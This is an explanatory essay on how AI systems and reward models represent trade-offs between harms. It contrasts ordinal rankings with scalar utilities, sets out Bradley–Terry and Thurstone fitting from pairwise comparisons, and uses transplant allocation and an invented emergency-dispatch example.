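# Scalar and ordinal representations of trade-offs between harms in AI systems

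## Harms, rankings and numbers

An AI system that must choose who bears which harm needs some representation of which harm is worse. It can use a scalar utility, which gives each outcome a single real number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It can also use an ordinal representation, which keeps only the order of the outcomes, so a death ranks below a broken leg with no indication of how far below. Some decisions need only the order, but when a decision depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, the two kinds of system can choose differently.

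Economists argued over whether to measure preferences or only rank them long before anyone built AI systems that weigh harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the argument to Vilfredo Pareto, who held in the early twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure and that social scientists should make do with judgements of better and worse. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and proposed removing quantities of utility from economics altogether. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced them in 1944, this time deriving them from choices between gambles.

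In AI the question comes up in training. Developers mostly align large language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people make pairwise comparisons, marking the better of two responses without saying how much better it is. Developers pool these comparisons and often fit a reward model to them, a program that nevertheless outputs one number per response. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) object that this procedure largely sidesteps the problem of reconciling people who disagree. They test alternatives on real human judgements about cases where somebody loses, namely kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and trolley problems.

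Researchers also fit numbers to trained models' choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, and computed a utility for each state. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to harm, using judgments of which of two harmful actions is more severe. Scores on a single scale reproduced those judgments almost perfectly.

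Organ allocation is an older case of ranking people by a number. Every candidate for a lung transplant in the United States has a Composite Allocation Score, and the candidates with the most points for a given organ come first. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal health agency in charge, lists the weights as 25% for expected survival on the waiting list, 25% for expected survival after the transplant, 15% for biological difficulty of matching, 25% for access (children and people who once donated an organ) and 10% for the efficiency of getting the lung to the patient. An emergency change raised the weight for efficiency to 15% and reduced the others proportionally. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital, objected that older patients with fibrotic lung disease would lose offers from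 distant donors.

In an invented example, an emergency dispatch system has too few crews and must choose among three plans. Plan P results in one death in the North district. Plan Q results in forty broken limbs in the South district. Plan R covers both districts but relies on a poorly secured backup network, and results in the medical records of ten thousand people being leaked. Real systems do more limited work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, but the emergency professionals surveyed wanted it to start with jobs like transcription and translation. Seattle's fire department has gone further and used AI on live 911 medical calls since 2023, despite a 2019 memo warning of bias by accent, disability and race, according to EMS1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026).

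### Preference relations and utility functions

A preference relation is a set of comparative judgements that records, for two outcomes x and y, whether x is at least as good as y. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. The same logic covers claims about which outcome really is better, not only somebody's wishes, so a preference relation can describe a dispatch protocol as well as a person's tastes. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse relation, "at least as morally wrong as", which follows the same logic.

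The two most important properties of a ranking are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Transitivity can fail when different features of the options decide different comparisons. Suppose the dispatch system compares plans two at a time and decides by whichever difference stands out most. It prefers Q to P because nobody dies under Q, R to Q because nobody is physically hurt under R, and P to R because P affects one person while R affects ten thousand. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle in which every plan loses to another, so they give no guidance when all three plans are available.

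The best-known argument against such circles is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. Starting with A, she pays for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument assumes some sum of money small enough to be worth paying at every step. It is less obvious what would replace the ten cents when the options are deaths and data leaks, though the circle is a problem for the dispatcher even if nothing does.

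A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each outcome so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when x is better than y. If the list of outcomes is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists. One way to construct it is to give each outcome the number of outcomes it is better than. If the dispatch system ranks R best, then Q, then P, they get 2, 1 and 0. For infinite sets of outcomes, the two properties are not enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, rely on a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu that adds continuity, roughly the requirement that very small changes in two outcomes never reverse a strict preference between them. They also note that applying any strictly increasing function to a valid utility function produces another valid one, so the existence of a utility function shows very little about whether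 harms have sizes.

### What the numbers can bear

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard way to work out how much a set of numbers means. He classified scales by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

An ordinal scale permits any change that preserves order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale permits only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, which reset the unit and the zero. Converting centigrade to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, as is converting dates from one calendar to another. The temperature conversion preserves ratios of differences but not ratios of temperatures, so it makes no sense to call one such temperature twice another. A ratio scale, such as length or a count, has a zero that means none of the quantity is present, so it permits only multiplication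 by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches.

Here are four ways to number the dispatch plans, all with R best and P worst.

| Numbering | P (one death) | Q (forty broken limbs) | R (records leaked) | Step from P to Q, divided by step from Q to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1/9 |
| D | 32 | 194 | 212 | 9 |

If the four rows are read as ordinal scales, they are all the same representation. The numbers have no unit and no zero, and the last column is meaningless. If the rows are read as interval scales, B and D are still equivalent, because D is B converted as if from Centigrade to Fahrenheit, but A and C now mean different things. In B, avoiding the death is a large improvement and going from broken limbs to leaked records is a small one, while in C the reverse is true. If the rows are read as ratio scales, B and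 D also conflict.

Harms can be counted on a ratio scale, but the count does not establish how much worse one outcome is than another. Forty broken limbs are twice as many as twenty, but they may not be twice as bad.

People often agree on how to rank harms but disagree about how far apart they are. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, keeps its severity levels ordinal for this reason. Annotators may reliably put minor inconvenience at 1, financial loss at 2 and bodily harm at 3, but still disagree on whether the two steps are equal. Averages of these levels are not meaningful, because they depend on the numbers chosen as labels. One inconvenience and one bodily harm average 2, the same as two financial losses. Relabeling bodily harm as 10 keeps the order but raises the first average to 5.5. Stevens thought that means on ordinal scales were strictly improper, but observed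 that psychologists computed them anyway with fruitful results. He advised caution with the conclusions, which is harder to exercise when software acts on the average automatically.

A medical example in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows how much the ranking of treatments can depend on the spacing between the numbers given to their outcomes. The outcomes of treating tuberculosis have a natural order, with a cure without side-effects at the top. If the numbers rise in equal steps, moving from latent infection to a cure with side-effects is worth exactly as much as eliminating the side-effects. Another numbering, from 0 to 10, puts the various forms of the disease between 3 and 5 and the two cures at 9 and 10. Both numberings preserve the order of the outcomes, but with a suitable choice of numbers that also preserve it, the three treatments being compared can be ranked in any way.

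### Three things called "ordinal"

A full ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, and it may contain ties. Each outcome includes the amount of harm, so one death can rank as worse than forty broken limbs but better than forty thousand. Wasson and colleagues mean this kind of ranking when they test whether an ordinal ranking can represent a language model's moral choices.

"Ordinal" can also refer to a ranking of kinds of harm with lexical priority, meaning that any difference in a higher-ranked harm outweighs every difference in a lower-ranked one. If death ranks first, injury second and loss of privacy third, P is the worst plan however many limbs Q breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes this as absolute priority of one good over another, and reports Debreu's proof that no standard utility function can represent it. The proof requires amounts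 that vary continuously; for a finite list of plans, suitable numbers are easy to find. A rule that many people would call ordinal can therefore fall outside what economists call ordinal utility.

Finally, a partial ranking gives up completeness. The dispatch system might rank Q above P and treat R as incomparable with both, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Numbers can still be assigned so that better outcomes always get higher ones, but a higher number no longer implies a better outcome. Whatever number R gets, a reader who takes it at face value will see a comparison with Q that the ranking does not contain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply comparisons generally have to pick a side. Training data therefore tend to leave out such incomparability before anyone can represent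 it.

### Three things called "scalar"

The word "scalar" is also ambiguous. In its weakest sense, a scalar utility is an index of order, like the 0, 1 and 2 that came from counting wins, and contains the same information as the full ranking. Calling a system "scalar" in this sense describes only how its ranking is recorded.

An interval-scale utility contains more information than a ranking and needs more evidence. The usual evidence is a choice involving a lottery, an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities. If a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, then judging one plan exactly as good as a lottery between two others fixes where its utility lies between theirs. Suppose the dispatch system treats Q as exactly as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of P and a 90% chance of R. If P is set at 0 and R at 100, Q must be 90,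 as in numbering B. If the matching chance of P were 90%, Q would be 10, as in numbering C. The three plans have the same order in both numberings, so pairwise comparisons among the plans could not show which numbering is right.

A learned score is a third kind of representation, produced by fitting a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry or Thurstone, to pairwise comparisons. The scores look like an interval scale, but the distances between them are derived from how often one option is chosen over another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a good reason not to equate that frequency with importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the model assigns the two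 improvements the same size.

All three senses can appear within a few pages of one work. Mazeika and colleagues introduce utility as unique only up to order-preserving changes, then define expected utility over lotteries, then fit Thurstone scores to the frequencies of forced choices. Each step is clear in context, but a reader who remembers only that language models "have utilities" can easily mistake evidence for the weakest sense for evidence for the strongest. It takes an experiment to find out whether a learned score also predicts choices between lotteries.

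The lung score mixes the ordinal and scalar senses in another way. Only the order of the totals matters when an organ arrives, but the weights fix how much expected survival makes up for a given number of miles, and changing them changes who comes first. The score for kidneys was meant to work the same way. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes a plan to replace classes of patients that had "hard boundaries" with a composite score, and reports on 431 people who helped to set the weights. They compared attributes such as medical urgency and waiting time two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extremely important). The answers therefore recorded how strongly people favored one attribute over the other, information that reward models' training comparisons usually lack.

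Much of the dispute over scalar and ordinal values comes from mixing these senses. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticizes a "scalar fallacy", the adding up of weighted rewards so that enough helpfulness can offset a severe violation. The objection is to letting one kind of harm compensate for another, which an index of order need not do. Whitfill and Slocum criticize ordinal data because a comparison leaves out how much an improvement matters, and they want people to state that amount in money. Someone who defends an "ordinal" system because it puts death before everything else can agree with them about what comparisons leave out. Any disagreement would be over whether any sum of money, or any number of broken limbs, should be able to outweigh a death.

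## What a score learned from comparisons measures

A perfectly consistent judge, who gives the same answer every time the same two harms come up, provides only a ranking. Learned scores get their spacing from inconsistent answers. If people call a broken wrist a lesser harm than a broken ankle 55% of the time, and a lesser harm than a broken hip 95% of the time, a statistical model will place the wrist close to the ankle and far from the hip. Whether those distances reflect differences in how bad the injuries are depends on why the answers vary.

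### Two models of an inconsistent judge

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, it gives every outcome x a positive strength g(x). The chance of choosing x over y is x's share of the two strengths:

P(x over y) = g(x) / (g(x) + g(y))

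The odds of choosing x are therefore g(x) to g(y). Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. With the score u(x) = ln g(x), the formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. To get from a choice frequency p back to a gap, take the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

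The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's model, from 1927, starts with the judge's impressions. The impression that an outcome makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), and the judge picks whichever outcome looks better at that moment. If the two impressions are independent, their difference is also normal, so

P(x over y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

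where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A popular simplification, Case V, gives every outcome the same standard deviation. Bradley–Terry has a similar interpretation, with noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) that has the same spread for every outcome. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, accordingly treats the two simple models as members of one family that differ only in the curve linking score gaps to choice rates.

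### Fitting the scores

Maximum likelihood selects the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a judge prefers a broken limb to a death in 99 of 100 trials. If the underlying choice rate is p, the probability of that record is proportional to p^99 × (1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.99, so the fitted gap between the two scores is ln 99, or about 4.6. With many outcomes, a computer adjusts all the scores together. A Bradley–Terry fit is complete when each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

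Cattelan analyzes the choices of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six foreign universities two at a time. With Stockholm at 0, the Thurstone scores put London at 0.98 and Paris at 0.56. The gap of 0.42 implies that a student would choose London over Paris 66% of the time. In the survey, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If each undecided student counts as half a vote for each university, London's share is also 66%.

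A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network. Training maximizes the same likelihood, and the network can then score responses that nobody has compared. But large training sets usually contain each pair only once, so they don't provide a choice frequency for any particular pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that any information about preference strength must then come from how the network generalizes between comparisons.

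### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and therefore the predicted choices too, so the zero point is a convention. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, comparisons among dispatch plans cannot show whether the best plan is acceptable or only the least bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models, whose scores provide no reliable threshold for a good response. It proposes training on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" as well as on comparisons, which helps with the missing zero point but does not define the unit of the scale.

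The scores are measured in units of the noise in the judge's choices. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues write both models so that the choice probability depends on the score gap divided by a noise level, which they assume is known. For a judge of harms, the noise level is unknown, and standard practice is to set it to 1. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that multiplying all the scores and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged, so the value is arbitrary. Suppose a careful judge prefers the broken limb to the death 99% of the time, and a tired judge with the same values does so 90% of the time. The fitted gaps are 4.6 and 2.2, a difference due only to noise.

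Thurstone's full model, with a separate standard deviation for each outcome, is more realistic, but choice frequencies determine less about its values. Even at best, they leave the zero and unit open, because the frequencies stay the same if every mean shifts by the same amount or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number. With only three outcomes, there are three choice frequencies but four unknowns even after fixing a zero and a unit, so many different spacings fit equally well. Correlated impressions make the spacings even harder to determine. Cattelan gives an example in which a judge with equal variances for three outcomes makes exactly the same choices as one with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 and suitable correlations.

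Unanimity causes a different problem. If the judge prefers the broken limb in all 100 trials, the likelihood never peaks, because a wider gap always makes the record more probable. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Scores are finite if and only if, however the outcomes are divided into two groups, each group contains an outcome that is chosen over some outcome in the other at least once. If nobody ever chooses a fatal outcome over a non-fatal one, the gap between those groups is infinite, whether the judges give death strict priority or simply find all the questions easy.

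Software can still return a finite number if developers add a penalty for large scores, called regularization, but the number depends on the penalty. For the same 100 unanimous choices, the gap is 3.4 if the penalty is half the square of the gap, 5.2 if the penalty is a tenth as heavy, and 7.2 if it is a hundredth as heavy. Another common correction, adding half a vote to each side, gives a gap of 5.3 for 100 unanimous choices and 7.6 for 1,000, so death appears worse in a larger survey. Even without complete unanimity, very small probabilities are hard to estimate, and Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily large.

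If judges compare injuries only with injuries and data leaks only with data leaks, one can add any constant to all the leak scores without affecting the fit, so the comparisons don't determine the offset between the two kinds of harm. Cattelan makes the same point about two separate studies of beverages, which researchers can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. Comparing one injury with one leak often enough would fix the offset, but every trade-off between injuries and leaks would then depend on that pair.

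Researchers who measure the burden of disease have faced this problem with death. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 30,000 people, asking which of two hypothetical people, described to them, was healthier. They fitted the answers for 220 health states with probit regression, which uses Thurstone's normal curve. Because death was not one of the states, they needed a different kind of question to place the results on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). For this, some respondents compared the benefits of life-saving programmes with those of programmes that prevent disease.

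Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, collected comparisons from 3,994 Dutch adults. They describe their probit estimates as on an arbitrary scale, and they took the anchor from earlier international weights because online surveys had produced poor answers to the questions about programmes. They acknowledge that the Dutch weights therefore do not reflect how the Dutch public trades off fatal against non-fatal outcomes. They also converted the estimates with a flexible curve, which can stretch one part of the scale and compress another. A recent forearm fracture received a weight of 0.029 and one of the femoral neck 0.099, but the ratio between those weights depends as much on the anchor as on the comparisons.

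### Two broken limbs and a death

Suppose a judge prefers a broken limb to a death 99% of the time, and no harm to a broken limb 99% of the time. The gap in score at each step is 4.6, so if no harm scores 0, a broken limb scores −4.6 and a death scores −9.2. A dispatch system that adds up scores across victims will treat two broken limbs as equal to one death, and will let one person die to prevent three broken limbs.

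The fit does not justify adding the scores. The −4.6 reflects how reliably the judge distinguishes one broken limb from no harm. The comparisons did not include two broken limbs, which would get their own score if they did. The sum would be right only if the judge, comparing two broken limbs with a death, were equally likely to choose either.

The model allows gaps between scores to be added. The gap from death to a broken limb plus the gap from a broken limb to no harm equals the gap from death to no harm. But these gaps are between single outcomes, so their sum doesn't measure how bad it is for the same harm to happen to several people.

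If a judge prefers no harm to a broken limb with odds of 99 to 1, the gap between their scores is 4.6, the logarithm of those odds. If the judge also believes that a death is as bad as 1,000 broken limbs, summed scores match this belief only when the gap between a death and a broken limb is 999 times 4.6. The judge would then have to prefer the broken limb to the death with odds of 99^999 to 1, a number with 1,994 digits. Nobody is that reliable, and no survey could detect such odds. Once people almost always choose no harm over a small harm, their choice rates can barely rise any further, so the rates provide little information about how much worse a large harm is.

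Even the equal steps in the example come partly from the use of logarithms. Written as strengths, the same fit gives death 1, the broken limb 99 and no harm 9,801, and it predicts exactly the same choices. But the step from a broken limb to no harm is now 99 times the step from death to a broken limb, as if preventing the fracture mattered far more than saving the life, which is absurd.

The spacing also depends on the assumption of equal noise. With equal standard deviations, Thurstone's model also gives the two steps the same size. But suppose the judge's impression of a death varies ten times as much as the other two impressions, perhaps because the word brings to mind a different death each time. Then the same two 99% rates imply that the step from death to broken limb is about seven times the step from broken limb to no harm. A researcher could distinguish equal from unequal noise by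 asking the judge to compare no harm with death many thousands of times. The judge would choose the death about once in 600,000 trials with equal noise, and about once in 250 with unequal noise.

### When a close call means a small difference

The 99% example is the worst case for learned scores, because rates near 100% give little information about the size of a gap. Near-ties are more informative, and Kaufmann and colleagues accept that a Bradley–Terry model can learn something about strength of preference from choice probabilities. If the noise is the same for every pair, a pair that splits 60 to 40 is closer in value than one that splits 95 to 5, with score gaps of 0.4 and 2.9. A researcher could then avoid extreme rates by arranging a series of harms from a scratch to a death, close enough together that judges waver between neighbours, and adding up the gaps. The total would rest on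 many measurable gaps instead of one guess about a probability close to 1. It would still not give the score of two scratches, but it would be evidence of how far apart a scratch and a death are.

The whole argument depends on the noise being constant, and researchers can check a consequence of this. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the 99% example, the log-odds are 4.6 from no harm to a broken limb and 4.6 from a broken limb to a death, so they must be −9.2 from a death back to no harm. This requires the judge to choose no harm over death with odds of 9,801 to 1. If the judge errs once in 1,000 such comparisons, the log-odds are only 6.9, the cycle sums to 2.3, and no set of scores fits exactly, even though the judge's ranking is still sensible.

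Developers can still fit scores when the condition fails, but the scores may not even rank the options correctly. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. Judges choose A 60% of the time against either B or C, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's faults are easier to see next to B. Most judgments favor the better option in every pair. With 100 comparisons of each pair, however, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. The fitted scores rank the options by total wins, so they put B first.

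Xing also looked for violations in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. This difference is enough to reject every possible set of scores at the 1% level, but the practical loss was only a few thousandths of a bit per vote. The violation may also come from pooling different voters and prompts, which raises further problems when the people compared bear different harms. Bradley–Terry looks like a good approximation for ranking chatbots. That result only weakly supports using it to set the distances between deaths, fractures and leaks, which differ from each other in more obvious ways than chatbots do.

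Scores can pass the cycle test without measuring severity alone. Suppose judges avoid vividly described harms, and a vivid description lowers a harm's score by the same amount in every comparison. Every cycle would still sum to zero, but the scores would combine severity with vividness.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* gives a more direct reason to doubt constant noise. In that 2024 paper's model, a comparison is easier when the difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options' features are. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect. Almost everybody would choose a broken arm over the same broken arm plus a bruise, so a score that assumes constant noise would exaggerate how bad the bruise is, as with the spelling error in Whitfill and Slocum's example. Choosing between a serious injury to one person and a leak of ten thousand people's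 records is much harder, because it requires a trade-off between very different features. Judges might split evenly on that choice because the harms are about equally bad, or because they don't know how to compare them.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses moderate utility, a compromise that lets some pairs be harder to compare than others but requires difficulty to behave like distance, so if x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, then x and z cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare. Researchers can test this against choices, but they then have to estimate how hard each pair is to compare as well as the value of each outcome.

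The assumption that noise is constant is probably most plausible when one judge compares harms of the same kind, described in the same way, and neither harm is worse in every respect. An example might be two injuries where the more painful one heals faster. The assumption is least plausible for choices between unlike harms, which are the choices a dispatch system most needs help with.

Inattention can make options look closer in value than they are. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. A one-line description of a data leak might not mention that the records reveal where victims of domestic violence live, and judges who would care strongly about that could split 50 to 50. Xing shows that, even without other biases, choices reveal only the product of the judge's attention and the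 difference in value. More votes improve the estimate of that product but do not separate attention from the difference in value.

### Evidence of strength beyond the choice

One remedy is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Cattelan describes models for answers such as "strong preference" and "mild preference", which estimate how large a gap moves a judge from one category to the next. However, people use the categories differently, and some never use the extremes. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for amounts of money to address the same lack of information.

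Response times are easier to collect, since a computer can record them automatically. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, and average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. The participants also differed sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to the same gap, so one person's unit of noise did not reliably match another's. Judging bars is much simpler than judging harms, and a quick answer about a death could come from a firm rule as easily as from a large gap between the harms.

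ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, can use response times or other signs of preference strength without assuming an exact formula for them. It first groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one annotator. Within each group it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest, perhaps with the fastest answer first, and places an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. It then trains the reward model so that the gaps between the two options' scores follow this order. Ranking the artificial item last also pushes each gap above 0, in favour of the option the annotator chose. For a group with only one comparison, this is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

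The method uses only the order of the strengths, but ranking differences between outcomes is much more informative than ranking the outcomes themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences fixes utility up to a linear transformation, which makes it an interval scale. "Saving the life matters more than preventing the fracture" ranks two differences, and no set of pairwise comparisons between single outcomes contains that judgment.

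In simulations where the true utilities were known, ResponseRank recovered the distances between them better than Bradley–Terry did, and needed 61% to 83% as much data to match its performance. Results were more mixed with real text from MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Ranking comparisons by how much the annotators agreed improved accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, possibly because they also included the time annotators spent rating and justifying their choices.

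The gain on real text shows that the model got better at picking the preferred response, but not that the distances were right, since nobody knows the true utilities of those responses. Agreement, the most successful signal, is another form of choice frequency, so it has the weakness shown by the 99% example. If four annotators all rank a death below a broken limb and a broken limb below a bruise, the method receives two preferences of equal strength.

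## What a ranking settles and what needs a scale

Gaps between learned scores are a poor guide to how much worse one harm is than another. A system can still trade harms off without these gaps if the outcomes it ranks include amounts of harm, because the ranking then already contains exchange rates between harms.

### Exchange rates inside a ranking

Suppose the dispatch system ranks one death as equally bad as forty broken limbs. Any numbering that preserves this ranking must give the two outcomes the same number. The ordinal ranking therefore determines the exchange rate of forty broken limbs to one death, without needing a unit or a zero.

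Economists draw trade-offs like this as indifference curves. With deaths on one axis and broken limbs on the other, each point is a complete outcome, and a curve joins points that are equally bad. The slope of the curve is the exchange rate, which can change from point to point. For example, suppose the system ranks outcomes with d deaths and b broken limbs by the utility u = −(30d + 10d² + b). A second numbering, v = −u², gives the same ranking.

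| Outcome | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 0 |
| 1 death | −40 | −1,600 |
| 40 broken limbs | −40 | −1,600 |
| 100 broken limbs | −100 | −10,000 |
| 1 death and 60 broken limbs | −100 | −10,000 |
| 2 deaths | −100 | −10,000 |

The last three outcomes lie on one indifference curve. Along it, the first death replaces 40 broken limbs and the second replaces 60, and these trade-offs are the same in every numbering that preserves the ranking. The relative distances between outcomes can vary. Two deaths are 2.5 times as far from no harm as one death in u and 6.25 times as far in v, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either figure. Hicks and Allen could propose dropping quantities of utility because the theory of consumer choice under certainty needs only the slopes of the indifference curves.

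A rich enough ranking can produce a scale. In the example, one death ranks level with forty broken limbs, and one death plus forty broken limbs ranks level with eighty. If an outcome's number must be the sum of a part for deaths and a part for limbs, then the first forty broken limbs and the next forty must add the same amount. The numbering u is such a sum and v is not. Debreu showed in 1960 that, for harms that vary continuously and under some technical conditions, all the additive numberings of a ranking differ only in their zero point and unit. This requires assuming that harms add, and not every ranking satisfies that assumption.

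Scalar and ordinal representations are equivalent for a single choice among outcomes that are certain. A system that picks the available plan with the highest u also picks the one with the highest v, whatever the limits on crews or money.

### Ranking only the kinds of harm

A list that ranks death as the worst harm, injury second and loss of privacy third contains no amounts, so it contains no exchange rates. We need a further rule, such as lexical priority, to decide whether plan P, with one death, is worse than plan Q, with forty broken limbs.

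Another common rule is to give each kind of harm a severity number and multiply it by the number of people affected. With 3 for a death, 2 for a broken limb and 1 for a leaked medical record, P scores 3, Q scores 80 and R, with its ten thousand leaked records, scores 10,000, so the death is the least bad of the three. With 100, 2 and 0.001, the scores are 100, 80 and 10, and the death is the worst. Both sets of numbers rank the kinds of harm in the same order, but a death is as bad as three leaked records under the first and 100,000 under the second. A developer who multiplies severity numbers by headcounts has therefore chosen exchange rates between harms, possibly without noticing.

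### Many decisions and one system

Rankings of complete outcomes can also be insufficient when each ranking covers only one decision and a single system has to make many. Suppose a city must choose between two versions of its dispatch software. On one type of call, version A saves a patient who would die under version B. On two other types, B gets a splint to the patient ten minutes sooner. Ranking the outcomes separately for each type of call shows that A is better on one and B is better on two, but not which version the city should install.

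Whitfill and Slocum prove a general result of this kind for language models. They treat a model as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They assume that the developer has a complete and transitive preference between whole models that also meets two standard conditions on lotteries. The training data consist of pairwise comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. They show that no algorithm using only such data, however many comparisons it has, can pick the developer's most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models.

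The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second to prompt 2. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm given them returns the same model to both developers, and at least one doesn't get the model they prefer.

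In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each, A is far better overall.

The conflict arises only if the developer cannot have both improvements. If some feasible model gave the best response to every prompt, the separate rankings would be enough to identify it. Training seldom allows this, because the network has limited capacity and developers usually keep it close to the original model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher at the end than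 at the start.

The theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* concerns data with no comparisons between a change on one prompt and a change on another, so it does not show that order itself is the problem, although the title suggests this. A developer's preference between whole models is also a ranking, but of larger outcomes. Asking whether the developer would rather have the medical correction or both spelling corrections requires only a pairwise comparison, and the answer would settle the example, just as comparing one death with forty broken limbs settles an exchange rate.

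Ranking every combination of improvements is difficult because there are so many. Two real models differ on a vast number of prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. With a common scale, people can instead measure each improvement separately and add up the results.

### Pricing the improvements

The scale that Whitfill and Slocum propose is money. Their labelers saw two responses to a prompt and entered the most they would spend to get the better one instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, training chooses a score r so that the difference r(x, y′) − r(x, y) is as close as possible to w, measured by squared error. The value of a model is then a sum over prompts and responses:

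U(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. A second theorem shows that with enough accurate data, maximizing this sum does select the developer's preferred model. An improvement worth 5 then really does outweigh four improvements worth 1, which is more than anyone can claim for steps on a rating scale from 1 to 5.

Five labelers made more than 25,000 of these judgments, on conversations from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. They reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. One labeler set a price of 6.34 on replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures. For a pair of accurate descriptions of the nuclear family, the price was 0.13.

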